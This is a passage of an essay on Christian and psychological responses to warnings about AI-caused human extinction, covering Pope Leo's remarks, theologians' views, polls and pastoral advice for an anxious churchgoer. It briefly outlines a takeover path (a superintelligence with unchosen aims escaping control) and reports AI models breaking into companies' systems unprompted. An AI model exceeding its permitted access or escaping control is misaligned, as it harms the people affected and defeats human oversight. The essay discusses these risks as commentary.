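Journalists chose different parts of this for their headlines. The full headline of McLellan (2026), *Pope Leo says alarm over AI is not 'fake news'*, includes the phrase "remains optimistic", while the full headline of Dulle (2026), *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*, mentions his refusal to sit back. Both are accurate, and the combination is reasonable. Someone may be fairly confident that a disaster can be prevented because he sees people working to prevent it, and he will want them to continue.

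### Whether this is grave concern without panic

Leo is "relatively optimistic" in the ordinary sense that he expects things to go fairly well, based on what he has seen people doing. A Christian may be an optimist about AI if the evidence supports it, as Volf was about his son's reading. The evidence Leo gave is thin, though. Many people at Anthropic were seriously interested in preventing extinction, but Hubinger, one of the best placed among them, said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

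His optimism also reveals little about how likely he thinks catastrophe is. An optimist need only think a good outcome more likely than not, so Leo could have said the same thing whether he put the risk of extinction at 1%, 10% or 40%. Mares mentions Hubinger's estimate in the article, but in the remarks quoted there Leo neither accepts nor rejects it, and he doesn't say when the danger might arrive.

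Pope Leo showed serious concern without panic. He spoke of the destruction of humanity as something people need to prevent, and he rejected the complacent assumption that it will not happen. Many political leaders at the time were unwilling to say as much. It is harder to tell whether he was calm in the face of a grave forecast, because he did not say that he had accepted one, and someone who thinks the risk is small can be concerned but calm without drawing on theology.

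He also did not explain why he sleeps. He may trust God whatever happens, think people will probably solve the problem, or just be a good sleeper. The part of his answer about AI that Mares quotes does not mention God's promise, the resurrection or eternal life. But he had written about hope at length four months earlier, and he was taking questions on half a dozen subjects in a 23-minute press conference, so it would be unfair to read much into this omission. A pope also has good reason to sound calm in public, since a headline saying that he lies awake over AI would frighten many people.

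Only the first explanation would support the theologians' claim that hope can survive the loss of optimism. To test that claim, someone would have to ask Leo whether he would still sleep if he thought the work would fail. Bakhita's story is stronger evidence for the claim, because her hope came after years in which very little had gone well.

Leo also left open whether God would allow humanity to die out before Christ returns, the question on which Wygnanski and his critic disagreed. Leo seems to treat extinction as possible when he speaks of keeping AI from a point where it "could destroy humanity". But a Christian certain that some people would survive could use the same words about a disaster that killed nearly everyone, and would have almost as much reason to prevent it.

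## Other Christian answers to the extinction warnings of 2026

Pope Leo took the warnings seriously but did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was. Some other Christians who responded that autumn did, and they usually thought Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was too high. Their answers differ on whether AI could cause human extinction at all, why the writers are confident, and what readers should do. Some of what they call hope is a forecast that people have overstated the danger. The most concrete demands came from Christians who argued from human sin and the danger of idolatry.

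### Scientists who doubt the forecast

A week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* gathered reactions from British Christians in science and ministry. John Wyatt, a research scientist in the AI Christian Partnership, said that human extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that called for caution just as their share prices looked shaky, when outsiders had been calling for it for years.

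An atheist could have said either of these things. Merrifield's remark also contains a partial answer to itself, because if outsiders were worried for years, the companies did not invent the danger.

David Watts, a biophysicist, called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". He argued that machines could replace humanity only with robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia. He also thought that rival superintelligent factions would probably end up threatening to destroy each other.

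People lived without electricity when there were far fewer than eight billion of them, but a long blackout now would stop water pumps and food deliveries and could kill a large share of humanity, though probably not everyone. A war between superintelligent factions would also endanger the people living among them. Rejecting materialism doesn't remove the danger, because a machine doesn't need a soul to design a virus. Vinay Samuel argues in *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (Christian Daily International, 2026) that AI cannot be conscious in the way humans are. He may be right, but chess programs beat people without being conscious, so a Christian can agree with him and still accept a grave forecast.

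### The case against the alarm

Several secular writers share these doubts. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from a religion blog on Patheos, likewise identifies "the Humans Holding the Keys" as the threat.

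A fuller version of their case might start with the five things that must happen for AI to kill everyone. Someone has to build a superintelligence, it has to have aims that nobody chose, and it has to escape control. It then has to find a way to kill people everywhere, including on remote islands, and to manage without the workers who run its power stations. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%. Nobody has seen the later steps happen, so the forecasters have no record of predicting them successfully. The case might also include the present danger that criminals and governments can misuse existing AI, which a politician who spends the year on extinction has less time to address.

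This may be right, and it is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. But the total depends heavily on the chance assigned to each step. A system much better than people at everything would find the later steps easier, and if the last four each had an 80% chance, the total would be about 20%. Even a 3% chance would mean 240 million deaths on average. The contrast between dangerous people and dangerous machines is also less sharp than it was, since the models that broke into real companies' systems that summer did so without anyone asking them to.

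Some critics object that predictions of AI doom resemble religion. Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, interprets Leo's encyclical as countering the "secular apocalypses" that have spread in AI culture. The resemblance helps to explain why these stories are popular, but a prediction that resembles the Book of Revelation can still come true.

Comfort based on a forecast can quickly become outdated. In November 2025 the president of an American evangelical center argued in *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine* (2025) that the path to superintelligence was still "more science fiction than science". A year later the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027. The article also argues that even a superintelligence would fall far short of God's knowledge. No advance in AI affects that claim, so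 a frightened Christian would do better to rely on it than on the article's doubts about the path to superintelligence.

### Providence as a reason to expect survival

Joseph Mattera bases his confidence on the Bible. In *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026), he writes that the biblical future ends with Christ victorious, the dead raised and creation renewed, and "does not conclude with humanity being exterminated by its machines". Pieper and Moltmann also believed in this ending, but thought a catastrophe could come first. Mattera seems to say that the catastrophe itself won't happen, at least not in full.

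One of his arguments is that no company, government or machine has the moral authority to decide whether the human race should continue. That is true, but people can cause deaths without having the authority to, as drunk drivers do. Another is that God has stepped in before, as at the Tower of Babel, when he confused the builders' language and scattered them. The story shows that God can limit what people do, but not that he always will, and he did not stop the physicists at Los Alamos from building the atomic bomb.

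Mattera's strongest biblical support is Matthew 24:22, where Jesus says that nobody would survive a time of terrible suffering if God did not cut it short for the sake of the elect. Mattera acknowledges that Christians disagree about whether this refers to the destruction of Jerusalem or to the end of the age. God kept the promise in the first century if it refers to Jerusalem. If it refers to the end, some people will survive, but perhaps very few. Mattera also cites Noah's flood, which eight people survived, to show God's authority over humanity.

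So Mattera's argument has the same limit as the one Wygnanski's critic drew from the creeds, and Mattera accepts that people could cause enormous devastation. A pastor who believed him would be presumptuous in Aquinas's sense only if she took his argument as a reason to cancel, say, her congregation's meeting with a senator about AI safety. Mattera does not say she should cancel, though his arguments could easily make the meeting seem less urgent.

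Others draw different lessons from Babel. In the Evangelicals Now article, the Baptist minister Mike Jackson finds hope in the story as a reminder of "God's continuing plans for humanity". David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, thinks it shows people using technology to seek fame and security apart from God, and concludes that we should be cautious. Wilkinson's lesson is safer because it doesn't require knowing what God will do this time.

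### From hope to opportunity

In his 2025 WORLD column *Building hope in the age of AI*, Nathan Leamer, a technology policy consultant in Washington, begins with the traditional distinction between hope and optimism but does not maintain it. He quotes the political scientist Jon Askonas, who calls hope "a theological virtue, one that finds its proper object in God." For Askonas, the belief that all shall be well can come only from a conviction that God is the author of history. "In that light," Leamer continues, AI is an opportunity for Christian life as well as a threat.

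Leamer's examples are good. A church in northern Virginia uses AI to translate its services into nearly 20 languages for immigrants and refugees, and more than half the pastors in a Barna survey thought AI could help with research and administration. But the translations would work just as well if God did not exist, and they don't affect whether a later system could kill everyone. Leamer moves from hope in God to optimism about software, but the first doesn't support the second. He asks readers to use AI with discernment and wants denominations to study it.

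Matthew Harvey Sanders, who founded the Catholic AI company Longbeard, thinks that going ahead with AI is "absolutely worth the risk" (Clarke, 2026, *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world*). That might well be true of the risk of an outage, but if the risk includes a 10% chance of extinction, the benefits would have to outweigh an expected 800 million deaths. Most of the people in danger have also not agreed to take that risk.

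An Evangelical Theological Society abstract for *Hope and the Future of Humanity*, a book announced for 2026, distinguishes the two kinds of hope using Moltmann's terms *futurum*, the future that present causes can produce, and *adventus*, the future that only God can bring. It argues that transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond their present limits, and ecological thinkers can hope only for *futurum*, while Christians hope for *adventus*.

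The philosopher of religion Kevin Hector has objected that people cannot understand a future so different from the present. The abstract's answer is the risen body of Jesus, which was both continuous and discontinuous with the old one. In John's Gospel, his friends recognize his wounds, but he comes to them through locked doors. The answer is sensible, and the whole argument is a good reason not to expect paradise from AI. But it gives no grounds to expect that we will survive AI, since *adventus* could come after a catastrophe as well as before one.

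The abstract also cites the French thinker Jacques Ellul for the claim that the hope of eternity can enter only when human hope is empty. That is too strong, because many believers hope for both heaven and a cure. Losing human hope can also lead to death rather than to the hope of eternity, as it did for Frankl's fellow prisoner.

### Leaving the odds open

Alan Safahi, who builds AI for churches, refused to play down the danger when a pastor sent him a news clip about Coxon and asked for his view. "I will not tell you the risk is overblown," Safahi (2026) writes in *Neither Fear Nor Worship*, because neither he nor anyone else knows that. He thinks the race between companies is real and that safety loses out because it is harder to measure and to sell.

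His confidence comes from the belief that God gives people their worth, so they do not have to earn it by what they produce. A machine that writes better than you cannot make you unnecessary. This is a good answer to the fear of being replaced, but a mother who is afraid that AI will kill her children has a different fear. Their deaths would be terrible because of their worth, so the doctrine gives her a strong reason to try to prevent extinction and a weaker one to be calm about it.

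Safahi argues that people who expect AI to destroy us make the same mistake as those who expect it to save us, since one group treats it as a devil and the other as a god. But someone can think a virus might kill millions without treating it as a devil. Safahi also says frightened leaders freeze and leave the decisions to others. Some surely do, but Coxon was frightened and still acted, by resigning in public.

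Safahi recommends keeping a human answerable for every decision that affects people, checking what the AI tool produces, never letting it pose as a pastor, and watching how it affects the staff. A church could follow all this advice and have no effect on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. He answers that disasters grow out of small failures to check, once people carry the habit of not checking into their work on power grids and weapons. That is plausible, and his advice would be even better for the companies than for the churches.

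The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, published an essay adapted from its September 2026 book *The AI Apocalypse: A Survival Guide for Humanity*. The essay sorts commentators into doomers, boomers and scoffers without choosing between them. It cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction in the coming decades and compares this with a man's lifetime risk of sudden cardiac arrest. The comparison makes the figure easier to grasp but much less frightening, because a man's cardiac arrest, unlike extinction, usually leaves his family alive.

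The essay is mainly about what makes people human. It warns against a "humanity of the gaps", in which we define ourselves by whatever machines can't do yet and have to retreat each time they improve. It argues that AI cannot repent, make a sacrifice or answer for what it does, and recommends facing the future with "poise, hope, and realism." It also urges readers to join the public debate now, while society is still deciding how to treat AI. The argument rightly doesn't depend on whether the doomers or the scoffers are right, but it offers little guidance on how to survive.

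In *How to worry about A.I. without despairing*, published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, Sawyer (2026) tells readers that they are probably worried "for the wrong reasons—or at least not all of the reasons." Aquinas would agree that people can worry without despairing, since a person who fears a danger may still seek the good it threatens.

### Demands for law and a halt

Ted Peters, a Lutheran pastor and emeritus professor of theology, supported a pause long before September 2026. In *AI Warning* (Patheos, 2023), he explains why he signed that year's open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He argues that "what we fear is not intelligence but rather sin", and that only law can curb sin and limit the damage. The six months would give governments time to write the laws.

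Peters retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who starts a flood by magic and cannot stop it until his master comes home. "There is no master sorcerer to come to our aid," he writes. This is a surprising claim from a pastor, and almost the opposite of Mattera's claim about Babel. It need not conflict with hope, because Peters can believe that God will raise the dead without counting on God to repair a runaway machine.

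At the time, Peters thought people should fear human malice rather than superintelligence, partly because the computer scientist and theologian Noreen Herzfeld doubted that machines with general intelligence were close. By November 2025, in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology*, he put extinction by a superintelligence first of the two dangers that anguished people, ahead of bad actors using AI to dominate the world. His assessment of the danger seems to have changed without any change in his faith, which should be possible because hope is different from a forecast.

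Christian and Jewish leaders made the clearest demand in a joint statement. According to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, they want nobody to develop superintelligence until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public." They also say that people must refuse to worship AI, whatever it achieves. Their reasons are moral and religious, but anyone applying the rule would still have to predict what a system will do before calling it safe, and decide whose agreement is needed, because an agreement among Americans would not bind a company in China.

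Other church leaders have asked for less. About a dozen prominent evangelicals wrote to President Trump that they were optimistic about AI but worried about "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control." They asked only for an advisory council (The Christian Post, *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*). American Catholic bishops sent Congress ethical principles and policy recommendations in 2025 (USCCB, *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*). In July 2026 the Vatican hosted a meeting of Nobel laureates that ended in a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2026). That month Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, wrote that "we must shape AI before it shapes us" (Kim, 2026, in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*).

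In *Rejecting Doom* (2026), the Patheos blogger Henry Karlson says hope is what will let people work for a better world. It may do that for many people. But Peters supports a pause and new laws because of human sin, so Christians who feel little hope about AI have other reasons to act.

### The wish to be destroyed

In *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, published in *Arc*, a magazine about religion and politics, Emmett Rensin (2026) argues that AI probably won't kill us but that we wish it would. He calls promises to slow down and set limits "the smoker's oath", sincere but powerless against an old fantasy of annihilation by a judge who sees how wicked we are.

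Rensin takes the idea from psychoanalysts who wrote about suicide. Freud explained suicide at different times as displaced murder, as a longing to return to the state before life, and as an execution by one's own conscience. Gregory Zilboorg added in 1937 that it contains a fantasy of rebirth into a better life. Rensin sees the same mixture in Sam Altman's statements that the best outcome of AI is almost too good to imagine and the worst is "lights out for all of us." Sargeant (2026), in *AI’s Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, similarly argues that people in technology want AI both to humiliate us and to let them build God.

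For Rensin, the real horror is an AI that learns our love of justice from the Sermon on the Mount and then judges us. Most people who fear AI worry instead that it will not share our values. Rensin also finds in everyone the love of death that Moltmann had noticed in terrorists and fascists.

His evidence is thin. He points out that most people who die by suicide did not report suicidal thoughts at their last clinical visit, but it doesn't follow that someone who denies a wish to die is hiding one. A simpler explanation of Altman's words is that he thinks the technology could go very well or very badly. And if we all had this wish, it would be hard to explain why Coxon's post frightened so many people.

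Rensin shows how a longing for judgment can turn into a longing for destruction, and Christians have reason to distinguish the two. In Mary's song, God brings down the powerful and feeds the hungry, but a judge who killed everyone would kill the hungry too. If Rensin is even partly right about the people building AI, their promises to slow down are less reliable, which is an argument for laws that someone else enforces.

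## Whether hope helps people who fear AI doom

Jacob Coxon's resignation frightened many people, and most of the Christians who responded assumed that hope would help the people who were afraid. Whether it does is partly a question for psychologists, who have learned something about hope from people who worry about climate change but much less from people who worry about AI.

### How common the fear is

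*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. The question was whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). That is a low bar, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could truthfully say they are very concerned, given the stakes. We can therefore infer little from the 73% total about how likely people think extinction is.

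Polls with different wording give different figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed from 45% among conservatives. When YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% of Americans were concerned that it would end the human race.

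Doom anxiety is a persistent fear that humanity is about to be destroyed, strong enough to disrupt a person's life or actions. It is probably much rarer than concern. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. The headline's claim that these people don't care goes too far, since someone behind on the rent may sensibly put the cost of living first. Some may be complacent, some numb in Moltmann's sense, and others may see nothing they can do.

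Therapists do meet people with something more like doom anxiety. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses fears about AI at work and has "never seen an existential threat like this." The headline figure in KIRO 7's *1 in 4 Americans are anxious about AI* (2026) comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy. It covers every kind of anxiety about AI, and many of those people may be worried about their jobs.

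*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, divides the anxiety into five kinds, only one of which concerns catastrophe. The others are about keeping up with the technology, losing a job or role, living under systems that nobody can explain, and the blurring line between people and machines. Jo regards AI anxiety as a stress that can make existing problems worse, not as a diagnosis.

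The usual questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, is little help in counting people who fear extinction. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* lists some of its 21 statements, which are about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, depending on it and finding humanoid machines scary. Someone who lay awake every night worrying about extinction could get a low score. Other researchers have proposed existential risk as one of eight parts of AI anxiety. None of the figures above is a count of people with doom anxiety.

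### What psychologists measure

The American psychologist C. R. Snyder defined hope in terms of goals. As *The hope wheel* summarizes his theory, a hopeful person has a goal, can think of routes to it (pathways, or "waypower") and has the drive to follow them (agency, or "willpower"). On Snyder's scale, people rate how true statements are of them, such as "I can think of many ways to get out of a jam" (pathways) and "I energetically pursue my goals" (agency).

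Psychologists often measure optimism with the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver published in 1985. People say how much they agree with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." This is close to what theologians mean by optimism.

Neither questionnaire measures theological hope. Snyder's statements are about what people can do by their own power, while theological hope relies on God's help. When Josephine Bakhita was enslaved, she could not have thought of many ways out of a jam, and learning that God was waiting for her would not have given her any. The Life Orientation Test would probably not have detected her new hope either, since she could trust God without expecting the next year to go well. Conversely, a presumptuous person might score very high on both.

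A better questionnaire would need statements about what people rely on God for, and whether they would still rely on God if their everyday hopes failed. But many people would not know the answer to the last part until those hopes failed.

### Hope and worry about the climate

The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala has tested whether hope about climate change is more than wishful thinking. In 2012 she published two questionnaire studies, one of 723 teenagers and one of 381 young adults, which NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues* summarizes for teachers. She distinguished constructive hope, which comes from trusting that people can do something about the problem, from hope based on denial, which comes from thinking the problem isn't serious. Young people with more constructive hope did more for the environment, even after she accounted for their values,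 knowledge, gender and social influences. Those whose hope came from denial tended to do less.

In *Hope in the Face of Climate Change*, Ojala (2015) again found the two kinds of hope among high school students. Students with constructive hope were more likely to say that their teachers respected negative emotions about society's problems while talking about solutions. Such teachers may have given students hope, or hopeful students may have seen their teachers more kindly.

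Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, pooled 46 earlier results on hope and engagement with climate change, meaning things like supporting policies or changing one's own behavior. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

| What the hope was about | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|
| Taking action on climate change | 0.40 |
| Climate change in general | 0.13 |
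| Climate change not being a problem | −0.40 |

With a correlation of 0.40, hope statistically accounts for about 16% of the variation in engagement, and with a correlation of 0.13, less than 2%. These results support the theologians' suspicion that people use the word "hope" for very different things. They are not good evidence that hope makes people act, because acting may also make people hopeful.

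Experiments can separate the two, and their results are much less encouraging. When researchers tried to raise people's hope, engagement rose by only 0.08 of a standard deviation on average. This means a random person from the hope group would be more engaged than a random person from the comparison group about 52% of the time. This gives preachers reason to doubt that a hopeful sermon will move people to act, although a short message in an experiment is a poor substitute for years in a church.

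These findings concern what people do, but a frightened person also wants to know whether hope will make her feel better. The closest evidence comes from Ojala (2012), a separate study of how Swedish 12-year-olds cope with climate change, which measured life satisfaction and negative feelings. Children who concentrated on solving the problem tended to have more negative feelings, apparently because they also worried more. Children who looked for meaning, for example by trusting scientists and other people to help, or by noticing good trends without denying the bad ones, tended to have fewer negative feelings and be more satisfied with their lives. Those who played down the danger tended to do less about it.

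So work may not be enough to calm anyone, and trust may be what helps. But the children trusted other people, not God, and Ojala measured everything at one time, so perhaps happier children found it easier to trust.

Adults can distrust their own hope. In *A wise person plants a tree*, an interview study in Poland, people said they needed hope to protect their mental health and stay involved, but disapproved of the naive hope that technology would solve climate change without sacrifices. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* describes climate scientists who wrote about their feelings for a public project. Some had "logic based" hope, which came from noticing specific improvements, while others had "wishful" hope, with no idea how things might improve. Logic-based hope had declined among those who wrote a second time.

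Volf or Pieper would predict such a decline in hope that comes from good news. These researchers did not examine whether hope in God holds up better when the news gets worse.

### Religion, distress and the end of the world

Psychologists of religion have studied how believers cope with illness, bereavement and other troubles. Kenneth Pargament distinguished positive religious coping, such as seeking God's support, from negative religious coping, such as feeling abandoned or punished by God. In 2005 Gene Ano and Erin Vasconcelles combined 49 studies of both kinds. Positive religious coping correlated at 0.33 with signs of doing well, such as growth and life satisfaction, but only at −0.12 with distress. Negative religious coping correlated at 0.22 with distress.

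If fear of AI works like other troubles, faith may do more to help frightened people live well than to take their fear away, and some religious ideas may make the fear worse. That assumption is very uncertain, since most of the people studied faced something that had already happened to them or their families. None of the studies described here tested the effect of Christian hope on fear of AI. Jo also notes that few studies have examined treatments of any kind for AI anxiety.

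More direct evidence shows how beliefs about the end of the world are related to support for preventing it. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Nearly a third thought the world would end within their lifetime. Each participant read about one of five types of global risk, with AI as an example of the technological type. Those who believed that a divine force would cause the end were less willing to support extreme measures against the risk, even after the researchers accounted for political conservatism and religious fundamentalism.

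This may be weaker evidence than it looks for the old complaint that hope in another world breeds resignation in this one. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the extreme measures included martial law and spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem. A Christian could oppose martial law and still want strict tests for AI models. In the survey, people who expected the end to be good were more willing to support extreme measures, but they also tolerated more risk. The researchers found this puzzling. Moltmann might not have, since he thought people who expect a new world become impatient with this one.

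In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Matthew Billet, the lead researcher, says that people who think their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow the end can tolerate threats that distress others. Christians who trust God to renew the world and believe they have a task in the meantime hold a similar view. But Billet said this in an interview, and the survey did not measure whether anyone's distress fell.

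### Fry's use of Moltmann

Alex Fry, a sociologist of health and illness at Bournemouth University, thinks Moltmann could help people who find AI threatening. His *Moltmann, the Common Good, and AI* (Sarum College, 2024) describes a sense of "existential threat", by which he means anxiety about living with AI rather than about extinction. He has in mind a life in which AI deepens inequality, companies track what people do online, and work leaves people estranged from themselves.

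Fry complains that most responses go straight to policy. He says policy is necessary but doesn't help people understand why the threat matters so much to them, so the anxiety remains. He thinks people also need "meaning-making", that is, making sense of their knowledge, their relationships and themselves. He thinks theology can help with this in societies with a Christian past.

Fry draws on three of Moltmann's books. *God in Creation* traces the habit of treating the world as an object to master, and Fry sees AI as a late result of that habit. *Theology of Hope* gives him the idea that salvation has to address people's present suffering. *The Crucified God* describes a God in relationship with creation, and Fry suggests that people who feel isolated could find a remedy in seeing how closely God has connected them with others and the world.

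This could help a warehouse worker who feels like part of a machine. It offers less to someone who fears extinction, and Fry leaves out the part of Moltmann's theology most relevant to that fear, the promise that God will raise the dead. Fry also asserts that meaning-making can reduce anxiety but doesn't test the claim, although Ojala's study of 12-year-olds provides some support for it.

### A churchgoer who cannot sleep

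Suppose a churchgoer named Ruth believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. She has two young children. For a month she has slept about four hours a night, and when she wakes she reads AI news on her phone. Her estimate is high, but some experts have given similar figures, so her pastor cannot treat it as a delusion. He considers three things he might say.

The pastor could tell Ruth that AI will not cause human extinction, because the forecasters are wrong or because God will not allow it. But that asks her to believe another forecast. If her estimate came from one alarming post, looking at better evidence together would be worthwhile, and her estimate might reasonably fall. But the pastor doesn't know that humanity will survive. If the forecasts get worse next month, his assurance will fail, and she may start to doubt what he says about the resurrection as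 well.

Seeking reassurance can also become a habit. Jo warns that people who keep searching for AI news to calm themselves may end up more anxious, and the same could happen to a churchgoer who asks her pastor every Sunday whether everything will be all right. If she believes his reassurance, she may conclude that nobody needs to do anything, like the young people whose hope came from denial.

He could tell her instead that heaven makes extinction unimportant. She may already believe that God will raise her and her children, but it does not follow that their deaths would hardly matter. In John's Gospel, Jesus weeps for Lazarus even though he is about to bring him back to life.

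Ruth might take this reply to mean that she loves her children too much. If she has thought of suicide, she might take it to mean that death would be welcome, which makes this the most dangerous of the three replies. If she suspects that God has rejected her, talk of heaven will frighten her further. Pieper's deeper hope did appear in some of Plügge's incurable patients, but a pastor can't produce it by telling someone that what she fears losing is unimportant. He can tell her the Christian promise that nothing AI does will make God forget her children, which doesn't require her to care less about what happens to them.

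Or he could tell her that the danger is real and there is still work to do. To accept this, she has to believe that extinction is possible but not inevitable, that people can make it less likely, and that she has some small part in this. She does not have to change her 20% estimate. An atheist could tell her the same, but a Christian can add that the final outcome rests with God, so she can do her part without bearing all the responsibility.

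This reply has risks too. Ojala's problem-solving children worried more, and Ruth could easily end up campaigning at two in the morning instead of reading. A vague call to action might also leave her feeling responsible for eight billion lives. The pastor should therefore suggest a specific task with a clear end, such as writing a letter one evening to her senator in favor of independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans support in the Quinnipiac poll. Most of her work has nothing to do with AI. By her own estimate, her children have an 80% chance of not dying in an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, and they will need her to make breakfast, help with school and get enough sleep.

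Psalm 127 would suit someone who fears AI doom better than a lecture on probability. In the psalm, the guards watch in vain unless God watches over the city, and God gives sleep to those he loves. This implies that the city's safety is not entirely up to the guards, but not that they should stop watching.

The last reply is the best of the three because it does not play down the danger or depend on next month's news. But there is only indirect evidence that it would calm her, and it is not a treatment for a month of bad sleep.

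Ruth should see a doctor now. Jo lists poor sleep among the signs that the anxiety has become clinically significant, along with worse performance at work, withdrawal from other people, and suicidal thoughts or behavior. Other warning signs are an unshakable belief, for example that an AI is controlling her through her phone, and relying on a chatbot for comfort instead of friends or treatment. If Ruth says she is thinking of killing herself, the pastor should stay with her and call a crisis line or emergency services at once.

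A therapist could use cognitive behavioral therapy, which trains people to examine frightening thoughts and the evidence for them, including any habit of overestimating probabilities. It works more easily on "AI will make me worthless" than on a 20% estimate that some experts would share. Acceptance and commitment therapy may fit Ruth better, because it doesn't require her to decide whether the forecast is right. She would practice noticing the thought that her children will die without treating it as the event itself, and then ask what she can do today that matters to her, even while afraid. Jo also recommends choosing a few reliable sources and not checking them before bed.

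That approach is close to the pastor's last reply, and the two can be used together. He should not tell her that she would sleep if she had more hope. Aquinas did not regard the virtue of hope as a feeling, so a person can have it and still be afraid. A pastor who treats her insomnia as a sign of weak faith would give her another worry to keep her awake, and might delay the appointment she needs.
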